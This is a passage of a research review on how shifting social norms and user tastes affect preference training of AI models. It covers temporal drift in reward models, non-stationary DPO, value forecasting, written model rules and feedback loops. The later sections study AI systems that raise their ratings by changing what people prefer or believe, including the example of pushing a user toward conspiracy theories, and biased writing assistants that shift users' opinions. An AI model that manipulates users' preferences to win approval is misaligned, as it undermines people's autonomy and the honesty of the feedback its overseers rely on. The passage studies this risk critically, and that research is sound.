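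Where opinion had changed most, naming the older year brought predictions 0.03 to 0.05 closer to the real answers, while naming the newer year made almost no difference. Where opinion had barely changed, naming a year made predictions slightly worse, and the models predicted a noticeable change in about a third of these cases.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found much the same with four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used ten World Values Survey questions to place each of 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of values. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the distance. Six countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases, counting each model and country separately.

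### Missing knowledge, an old default or preference training?

Models may have too little information about the past. Saha and colleagues' filter doesn't rule this out, since a model can be right about Morocco in 2020 and have no information about Morocco in 2001. But the models had some information about the larger changes, because their predictions usually moved in the right direction. When attitudes to family life changed a lot, the models got the direction right 94% of the time, but for democracy and social inequality they did so only about half the time.

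Another possibility is that models default to an earlier period. Daryani and colleagues found that when prompts named no year, the models' answers best matched surveys taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before each country's latest one. This probably overstates the lag. A model with random errors and no bias towards the past would sometimes match an old survey best but never a future one, so its average lag would still be above zero. In *ChronoCulture*, guesses made without a stated year were closest to the newest survey 46% to 48% of the time. For Llama 3.3, that was slightly more often than if it had matched survey years at random. The models' default seems to mix several periods rather than reflect a single earlier one.

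Neither study can show whether preference training made the problem worse, because both tested only finished models. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to the copies of Tülu 3 saved at each training stage. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may contain information about the past that a date in the prompt does not elicit.

### Old labels and new posts

Tests of classifiers that detect abusive posts come closer to the problem of ageing labels. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled posts. They split each collection into training and test posts at random, then split it again by date, training on the oldest 70% and testing on the newest 15%. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes. For abusive posts, F1 combines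 the share a classifier catches with how often the posts it flags are abusive.

| Posts | Time covered | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

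The loss ranged from less than one point to 17 points. A classifier with extra training on hate speech did better on the first collection but still lost 13 points. It caught 84% of abusive tweets when the test tweets were chosen at random, but only 40% when it was tested on the newest ones.

Most of this loss seems to have come from new topics. Many of the newest abusive tweets were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, which the older tweets hardly mentioned. The classifiers had not learned that a tweet about wanting to slap "Kat" was about a woman. By contrast, the Chinese researchers had collected comments using general terms such as "feminism", and their classifier's performance barely fell over eight years. Both collections are dated by when the posts were written, not when they were labelled, so the test can't show whether people's idea of abuse had changed.

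News can have a similar effect. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) found that classifiers trained on German newspaper comments from before the Covid-19 pandemic did much worse on comments written during it. *HALTT* (2026) describes such sharp drops as a consistent finding, but the Chinese result is an exception. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 20 language models and found that fixed tests of hate-speech detection gave different results from tests that took account of changing language. A classifier's score on an old test is therefore a poor guide to how well it works now.

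### A year of votes on unchanged chatbots

The best long-term data on chat preferences come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or both being bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only fixed versions of models and compared votes on the same pair over time, so newer and stronger models could not cause the changes they found.

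For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People's choices between the two models were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, though it had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

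Harder prompts, which could also make people less satisfied, don't seem to be the main cause. Adjusting for the prompts' language, difficulty and length reduced the monthly rise only to 1.57 points. Among easy English prompts with a single reply, the rise was 1.30 points. Chen and colleagues also found that votes from the same voters, identified by network address, became harsher over time. But the records don't include the text of the prompts, so nobody could compare votes on identical questions.

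If these results hold elsewhere, comparisons will stay valid longer than ratings. A Bradley-Terry reward model uses only the difference between two scores, so it would not be affected if people became stricter about all replies by the same amount. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be affected, because a reply that earned a thumbs-up in 2023 might not earn one a year later.

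Some preferences may have changed even though voters' choices stayed steady overall. For example, voters might have come to prefer one model's jokes and the other's code, with the two changes cancelling out. The records include labels for prompts that call for creativity, so researchers could at least check those separately.

Chen and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and nobody seems to have published a test of a reward model trained on one year's chat votes and tested on a later year's. Keswani and colleagues tested models on later choices by the same people, but only over days and only about kidney transplants. Son and colleagues changed the preferences in their experiments by switching from one artificial judge to another partway through the data.

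A test on real votes would need extra comparisons to separate changed preferences from other causes of lower accuracy. Suppose a reward model trained on 2023 votes predicts 70% of other votes from 2023 but only 62% of a set of votes from 2026. If a new reward model trained on other 2026 votes predicts only 66% of that set, about half of the eight-point drop comes from the newer pairs being harder to judge, perhaps because stronger models write replies that are closer in quality. Researchers could then ask people in 2026 to judge the 2023 pairs. If the old reward model predicts 69% of these judgements, preferences have barely changed, and the rest of the drop comes mainly from unfamiliar prompts and replies.

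*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separated some of these effects but didn't look at changes over time. In one test, the same labellers had judged summaries of a different kind of text, and in another, different models had written the replies. In both, the scores implied by a DPO-trained model predicted preferences less well than a separate reward model did. DPO may therefore work less well than a separate reward model when prompts and replies change, even if people's tastes don't.

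### A test for humour

No clean test of this kind exists for humour. Zhang, Jain and colleagues split the contests in their *New Yorker* study at random, so their reward model was trained on contests held both before and after the test contests. The 74% accuracy they reported therefore does not show how well the model would judge captions from later years.

Their data would allow a better test. The 365 weekly contests cover about seven years. Researchers could train one reward model on the earliest 120 contests and another on the latest 120, setting some contests aside from each period for testing. Both should start from the same pretrained model and use the same number of pairs, with similar gaps in the crowd's ratings. If A(early, late) is the accuracy of the early-trained model on late contests, the average loss from using the wrong period is

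½ [A(late, late) − A(early, late) + A(early, early) − A(late, early)].

Each subtraction compares two models on the same contests, so it doesn't matter if the late contests are harder. If one set of training contests is better overall, it raises one difference and lowers the other by a similar amount, so the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the early-trained model gets 74% on early contests and 68% on late ones, while the late-trained model gets 71% and 72%. The early-trained model's accuracy drops six points, but the formula gives a loss of only 3.5 points because the late contests are also somewhat harder.

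Even that loss could come from new subjects in the cartoons or from a change in who votes. To measure changes in taste, researchers would need to ask people today to rate a sample of the early captions and, if records allow, weight their answers to match the ages and backgrounds of the original voters. They should leave out famous winners that people may remember. Finding little change would be reassuring about cartoon captions, but not about jokes on last month's news.

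### Why old preferences may still work

Much of what people want from a model may hardly change. A clear reply that answers the question was useful in 2023 and will probably still be useful in 2033. Some social norms have also been steady for decades, such as Americans' disapproval of extramarital affairs. If most preferences are this stable, an old reward model will usually be right, and its mistakes will be concentrated on subjects where norms have changed.

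Companies also replace their models often, so few people will be using a five-year-old assistant. But a new model can be trained on old comparisons, because collecting new ones is expensive. Training on newer text doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect current norms either. The models in Daryani and colleagues' study all came out years after most of the surveys used to test them, but they still missed part of the change, as did the models in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms.

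*ChronoCulture* suggests that putting today's date in the prompt does little without information about what has changed. Web search could supply that information. A model that looks up "queer" can find current usage, even if most of its training text is old. But it may still refuse a harmless joke containing the word if preference training rewarded such refusals.

There is little evidence on whether web search keeps a model's judgements current. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots with web search repeatedly scored the same political actions in the weeks before the US midterm elections. After 25 days, a chatbot's scores had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62, less than the gap of 0.67 to 0.88 between different chatbots on the same day. Much of the movement appeared after one day, probably because the researchers had changed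 the order of the questions. The researchers didn't compare the scores with public opinion, so the study can't show whether the chatbots were following it.

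## Can training be made to follow changing norms?

Developers can keep a model current by discarding the old comparisons, collecting new ones and retraining. This is expensive, and it wastes good data because most of the old judgements probably still hold. Researchers and companies have tried four cheaper approaches.

| Approach | What it requires | How soon the model can change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
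| Give recent labels more weight | A date on every label and an estimate of how fast preferences change | At the next round of training | It keeps outdated preferences or throws away good ones |
| Forecast the trend | Comparable judgements from several periods | Before the norm changes, if the forecast is right | Trends stop or reverse |
| Learn the norm during use | Examples of how a group or person behaves | During a conversation | The model copies irrelevant habits and misses changes that nobody mentions |
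| Write the norm down | Someone with the authority to decide what it is | Within days through instructions, more slowly through training | A rule conveys little about taste and can itself go out of date |

### Giving recent labels more weight

Son and colleagues adapted DPO to preferences that change. Their method, non-stationary DPO, lets the reward depend on time as well as on the prompt and reply, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

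p(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x,A,t) − r(x,B,t)).

Developers want the reward at the present time, T, but all their labels come from earlier. The method therefore trains on every pair with the usual DPO loss and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight of a pair from time t = γ^(T−t−1),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest pairs, from time T−1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a pair from 20 steps ago has a weight of 0.95^19, or about 0.38. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

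A suitable γ depends on how long a step is. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight every 13.5 steps, which is about two weeks if each step is a day and more than a year if each step is a month.

Suppose that ten labellers compare jokes A and B at each of 100 steps. For the first 80 steps, 80% of people prefer A. Then the public turns against it, and for the last 20 steps only 30% do. A model fitted to the weighted votes would give these estimates of how many people prefer A now:

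| γ | Weight of a pair 20 steps old | Estimated share preferring A | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 3 points |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 48% | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 36% | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 30% | 16 points |

With equal weights, the estimate is precise but 40 points too high. With γ = 0.5, it is right on average, but it depends on so few labels that chance could easily move it by ten points.

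Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained policy's reward can fall below that of the best policy for current preferences. Part of the error comes from too little data and part from stale data. With a well-chosen γ, the limit grows with the square root of the total change in preferences and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many under standard guarantees for fixed rewards. If preferences keep changing while developers collect the extra comparisons, the limit may not shrink at all. The proof covers only a simple class of policies and assumes that developers know in advance how much preferences could change.

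Son and colleagues used Llama 2 7B for their language-model experiments and simulated all the drift. In one test, they turned survey answers about world issues into preference pairs. The labels reflected American opinions for the first third of the 100 time steps, then shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the new country's preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Including the time step in each prompt made little difference.

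The other tests switched from one artificial judge to another. The advantage over ordinary DPO reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, but the two methods performed about equally well when it reversed 70% or fewer. Real norms rarely change enough to reverse most labels while a company is collecting a dataset, so the largest gains are weak evidence of how well the method handles ordinary drift. Even in the country test, the researchers had selected answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 points between the two countries. In one set of experiments, they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real developer would not know.

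When preferences didn't change, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO, so discounting old labels may do little harm. But with a single γ, old labels lose weight at the same rate whether they record a preference for clear answers or for jokes about last month's storm. Developers could use a different γ for each subject, but they would need to estimate how fast preferences on each one change and tell real change from noise.

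### Forecasting where norms are going

A model that follows changing norms will always be slightly behind them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, see value lock-in, which Weidinger and colleagues warned about, as a bigger problem. They propose training models to anticipate moral progress like the abolition of slavery.

To test this, they collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English. They trained two Llama 3 models on the text from each of nine centuries, and used these 18 models as stand-ins for people of that century. They then asked each model 5,104 questions to measure its values on 19 scales, such as how it chooses between conflicting moral rules.

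An AI model then learned from the preferences of each century in turn. One test scored how closely its values matched those of the current century, and another gave extra credit for matching later ones. Some versions of the model retrained on the newest preferences, while others trained on a forecast extrapolated from earlier centuries. For example, if 60% of people preferred a reply in one period and 70% in the next, a straight-line forecast for the period after that would be 80%.

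Forecasting had no consistent advantage. With a separate reward model, the best forecasting method scored 29.5 on the prediction test, compared with 23.3 for the best version without forecasting. With DPO, forecasting scored 31.3 at best, compared with 31.7 for retraining on the newest preferences. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They also found that their historical models reflected changes in values only to a limited extent, which is unsurprising because each began as a modern Llama model already trained on a great deal of recent text.

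Century-long steps are much too long to track changes in humour, and shorter trends can reverse. Extending a straight line through Gallup's 2016 and 2022 figures for American support for same-sex marriage gives about 78% for 2026, 13 points above the actual figure. Assuming no change since 2022 would have been off by only six points.

Even an accurate forecast may not be what users want. A joke that audiences will love in 2050 may not be funny today. The case for forecasting is stronger for moral questions, but developers would then be training a model on values that most of its users don't yet hold. They would need a reason to think the future values were better.

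### Learning a group's norms from its behaviour

People who join a new office usually pick up its sense of humour by watching their colleagues. A model that could learn norms in the same way would not need new training for every group or every change in norms.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this with groups of AI models that discuss difficult exam questions. Two members of the group follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If a newcomer follows the rule, the others share their reasoning. If it breaks the rule, they reply only "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules so that the newcomer could not have learned them in pretraining.

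Even with a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the rule, including when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. It did better when a separate model edited its messages to fit the group, but the improvement varied greatly with the rule and the editing model.

The editing models also copied habits that the group did not enforce. In one discussion, the only rule was to include a certain symbol, but individual members also liked to use a triangle or the words "side" and "velmish". The editing model described all four as compulsory.

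Wynn and colleagues then made copying interfere with the task by limiting messages to 200 words and giving group members long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the models mostly kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, otherwise the best editing model, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than 50%. A chatbot with this weakness might join a group of friends and adopt one person's catchphrase, yet fail to notice that nobody there jokes about illness.

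Arbitrary rules are a severe test, because real norms often resemble ones a model has seen before. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight models on more ordinary norms in 38 invented group chats. In one kind of group, friends respond to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. Each model read each chat and wrote the next message.

On average, the models followed the group's norm in 33% of chats. Asking them to fit in with the group's tone and habits didn't help. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a repeated pattern or norm, the average rose to 46%, but most of the gain came from two models. Claude Fable 5 went from 47% to 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 37% to 84%. GPT-5.5 barely changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

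The scores without the hint are low partly because Winiarek and colleagues left out chats in which a Gemini model's default reply already followed the norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the replies, including its own, so Fable 5's improvement is the more convincing of the two. It suggests that at least one model could often work out a group's norm but did not reliably do so without a hint. Preference training might teach models to do this by default if labellers read the whole chat before choosing between replies, but neither study tried it.

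### Keeping up with one person

When a model serves one user over several months, the problem is often noticing that an old preference no longer applies. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions. After she becomes a chief executive, she prefers direct advice, but she never tells the assistant.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of about 4,300 messages. Some users' preferences change after a life event, and these users mention the event without describing the new preference. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

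The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers had removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history. The models chose the outdated reply in 29% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The failure to update was therefore real but small, and the models had trouble identifying even preferences that had stayed the same.

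Searching the history for relevant messages lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. A message about a promotion doesn't mention how the user likes to receive advice, so a search for messages about advice is unlikely to find it.

Having the user state the change helped much more. Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

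An assistant could get that sentence by asking. Guessing is riskier, because an assistant that assumed large changes in preferences after every life event would usually be wrong. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after a planned event. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those changes may have been random inconsistency.

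A model can also change its weights as it learns about a user. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the main model fixed and gives each user an adapter, a small set of additional weights. A second network stores a compact summary of the user. When new messages arrive, it combines them with the summary and produces a new adapter in one step. It doesn't reread old messages, so the computation needed for an update doesn't grow with the length of the history. The summary takes up 8.7 megabytes per user, which could make it practical to keep personal data on a phone.

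Personalisation made the model's product reviews slightly more similar to the user's own. On a score for shared words that runs from 0 to 1, the reviews scored 0.279 without personalisation, 0.329 with a version that did not keep updating and 0.336 with continual updates. The gain from continual updates might come from the model having read more of the person's writing rather than from following a change in taste.

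In a separate test of changing preferences, Xie and colleagues altered the film genres that simulated users liked. Their method was right about every revised preference, compared with 33% for another updating method, and it kept 99.7% of the preferences that the update did not mention. The users stated their new preferences explicitly. Xie and colleagues leave for future work the harder case in which users scatter a few hints through unrelated conversation, which is closer to how people reveal their sense of humour.

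### Writing the norm down

If developers can describe a new norm, they may not need people to label everything again. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares two replies and picks the one that better follows a written rule. Suppose the old rule was to avoid the word "queer", and the new one allows it as a self-description but not as an insult. The model can relabel the pairs that contain the word, and developers can keep the other labels. Weighting labels by date can't separate the labels affected by the new rule from the rest.

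OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a few hard rules always apply, while most guidance on tone is a default that users can change. If a user asks for a roast, for example, the model should generally provide one despite a lower-priority rule against abuse.

OpenAI tries to write rules describing behaviour that it expects to achieve within about three months. Training can lag behind these rules, so a new rule does not immediately change behaviour. Adding instructions to every conversation works faster, and OpenAI did this within days to limit GPT-4o's flattery.

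Companies also adjust a model's tone between major releases. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its replies "more measured and grounded in tone". Outsiders can't tell from an announcement like this whether the change came from a new rule, new labels or something else.

### Asking the public

Someone still has to decide what the rules should be. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies collecting the views of around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports how OpenAI used similar public input to propose changes to the Model Spec.

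About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four replies to each and explained their choices. Three of the replies expressed different views of how the model should respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

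OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rule changes in two ways. In one, a model wrote changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the changes. The researcher noticed, as the automated method had not, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response would be impractical with many more participants. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

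This process needs far fewer human judgements than a full set of training labels. But participants were not asked whether the final rules reflected what they had meant. All of them could read English, and they saw only prompts that OpenAI had chosen, so the study could easily miss a change in norms on subjects those prompts did not cover.

The study used its AI judge to test rules, not to train a model, but it reveals a problem for training too. The judge had already learned from data related to human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If developers write a new rule that requires warmth, a judge may still reward whatever earlier labellers considered warm, because the new rule does not remove the preferences it has already learned.

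### What a rule leaves out

A rule can forbid a model to mock a user's classmate, but it is little help in choosing between two harmless dentist jokes. OpenAI accepts that tone and style "can be difficult to convey in prose", so its Model Spec includes examples of good and bad replies. These examples convey some taste, but they will become dated, as jokes do.

More detailed rules would help only partly. Spangher and colleagues' work on jokes suggests that developers may have to learn an audience's taste from its choices before they can write that taste down. Written rules are therefore better suited to changes in what is offensive than to changes in what is funny, which still require new comparisons from the audience.

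People also have to update the rules. According to OpenAI, most revisions follow public complaints, problems found during testing, changes in policy, or new products. Any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. A change in norms among people who rarely complain could go unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI lists as a limit of its public study that it did not capture how people's principles shift over time. Asking comparable groups the same questions each year would help to show when a rule needs revising. The company would still have to choose whether to follow the change. If the rule is published, outsiders can at least see that choice and object to it, which they could not do if a developer changed γ.

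## What if the model changes the preferences it learns from?

The methods for following changing norms assume that the changes come from outside the model, but a model that talks to millions of people may also change what they like. Suppose assistants tell many puns because a small majority of labellers preferred them. Users come to expect a pun when they ask for a joke. Some of these users then label the data for the next model, which learns that people like puns even more.

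Suppose 55% of people prefer a pun to a dry remark, and the reference model in every round is equally likely to produce either. With β = 0.1, the trained policy will tell the pun 88% of the time. If the share of people who prefer puns then moves a tenth of the way towards the share of puns they hear in each round, 58% will prefer puns when developers train the next model, and 84% will after ten rounds. This would happen even if every label accurately recorded the rater's preference. With β = 1, the policy would tell puns 55% of the time and tastes would not change, so the loop requires both training that exaggerates the majority preference and users whose tastes can be influenced.

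This feedback loop is a form of value lock-in. Collecting new labels doesn't break it, because they record tastes that the model has helped to create. Giving recent labels more weight, as non-stationary DPO does, would make the model follow those tastes faster. But people may tire of puns, and then the loop would correct itself. The experiments described below involve opinions and judgements, not jokes, so we can't tell from them whether lock-in or correction is more likely.

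### When the reward can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapted a standard model of decisions made in sequence, the Markov decision process. It normally has states s, actions a, probabilities for what happens next and one fixed reward function. They let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change:

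reward at step t = R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)),

next state and state of mind ~ T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

In the pun example, nothing rewards the model for changing anyone's taste. Carroll and colleagues consider training that does reward such changes. A system that maximises ratings over many interactions can succeed by giving people what they like or by making them easier to please. Ordinary RLHF may also reward influence, because labellers judge a reply after reading it. If the reply has changed a labeller's mind, the score reflects their new view. The risk is probably greatest when users rate their own long conversations.

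### Earlier, current or later preferences?

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them and would score each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who would score every exposure at +100, including the first. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals are:

| Exposures | Judged by Bob's initial preferences | Judged by his preferences at each moment | Judged by his final preferences |
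|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

Under Bob's initial preferences, the system should leave him alone. Under his final preferences, it should convert him even if it can act only once. Under his preferences at each moment, it should leave him alone if there is one step and convert him if there are three.

Following Bob's initial preferences looks like the safe choice here only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he were already a believer when developers learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him a believer, even if he later had doubts. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

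Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise.

| Definition | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Their preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Their preferences at the start | Can lock them in |
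| Natural shifts reward | The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping them improve on these |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, provided the system does not alter how they develop | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, which pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
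| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

(ParetoUD also rules out any policy that another qualifying policy could improve on by one set of preferences without doing worse by the rest.)

The researchers found cases where each definition either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful. They had assumed that the system knew exactly how Bob's preferences would change, so better measurement alone would not remove the problem.

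### An assistant that remembers who you were

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values V, the assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the user best in society as it is now. At each step,

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

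V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w_learn(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration.

The learning rate λ sets how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of the user's values. With λ = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the user's current values at each step. The parameter α sets how strongly the assistant pulls users towards its estimate of their values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", a term they acknowledge is unusual. The weight w_learn sets how quickly users learn from society directly.

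Suppose people are going off jokes about divorce. A user notices that friends have stopped laughing and begins to go off them too. The assistant's picture of the user is partly months old, so it keeps telling divorce jokes, and these make the old taste feel normal. If society's values move by v at each step, the assistant ends up trailing the user by v/λ, and the user trails society by

lag = (v / w_learn) × (1 + α/λ).

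This formula leaves out social influence and random exploration. With v = 0.002 and w_learn = 0.05, the default settings in the simulations, it gives:

| Assistant | α | λ | User's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | any | 0.04 |
| Moderate influence, moderate learning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Strong influence, slow learning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Strong influence, fast learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

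An assistant that updates slowly pulls the user towards values they left behind long ago. One that updates faster has a more recent picture of the user's values, so its pull does less harm, but the user still lags at least as much as they would without its influence.

Sudden changes gave similar results. In simulations with 1,000 users, recovery time after a shock rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adaptive alignment, in which α falls while a user is far from society's current values. Lowering α alone was not enough, because the assistant's picture stayed near the old values and the assistant pulled the user back once α rose again. Raising λ at the same time largely prevented this.

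In the model, society's norms can also follow what people value on average, which produces what the researchers call double stagnation. If norms respond to people as quickly as people respond to norms, norms change at half the speed that outside events would otherwise produce when assistants have no influence, a third of that speed when α equals λ, and a twelfth when α is ten times λ.

### Which assumptions produce the lag?

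All of these results come from mathematical analysis and simulation, with no human participants or language models. Nobody knows the value of α for a real assistant.

The most important assumption is that the assistant pulls users only towards their own past. If it pulled them towards E instead, the lag would be v / (w_learn + α), and a strong influence (α = 0.5) would cut the lag from 0.04 to about 0.004. An assistant with recent training data or web search might therefore speed up changes in values. The result applies best to an assistant that learns mainly from a user's history.

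The model also treats E as the right destination. If a society is becoming crueller, an assistant that holds users to their earlier values protects them, but the model would count this as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues accept this limitation. It makes adaptive alignment risky as well as hard to build, because a developer would have to decide which social changes users should follow.

Two simplifications probably exaggerate the danger. In the main simulations, α stays the same even when the model predicts that a user will rely on the assistant less. The population is also fixed, so no younger generation arrives with different values.

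### Do people move towards the model's views?

Experiments on writing assistants support the idea that a model's outputs can change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested text from a version of GPT-3 prompted to argue for one side.

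People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. The effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, so they were not simply accepting text to finish quickly. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with an assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. This effect is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few people noticed the influence, and even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

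The bias was deliberately strong, and the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted, because the survey came soon after the writing. But newer work suggests that the effect is not limited to opinions about social media. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, an information scientist who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not help.

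One explanation is that the assistant changes how people think while writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a shift from recalling ideas to evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone writing a wedding toast this way might improve a suggested pun and never recall the funny story they would otherwise have told.

### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

These experiments cover only half of the loop, since nobody trained a new model on the changed opinions. Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closer to testing the whole loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then did the same task, and each time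 saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers had been balanced before they saw any of the classifier's, but became more biased over time, reaching 61% "sad" in the last block.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. It reproduced a 3% bias when the researchers gave it accurate labels, but classified every group as sad when they gave it random labels with the same bias. Preference training with a small β similarly exaggerates a narrow majority. However, the researchers ran the feedback loop only once, and each face had a correct answer, unlike jokes.

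Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examined what happens when the loop continues. In their mathematical model, users estimate an unknown quantity from their own evidence and from an AI's reports, while the AI learns from the users. Each treats the other as an independent source, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. With N − 1 users, the group is certain to miss the truth when

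(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. With 100 users, both numbers need only be slightly above 0.1. The theorem is about false beliefs, so it doesn't apply directly to taste, but treating a user's agreement as independent evidence is a mistake that preference training could make too.

They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated ones how much to trust the authority.

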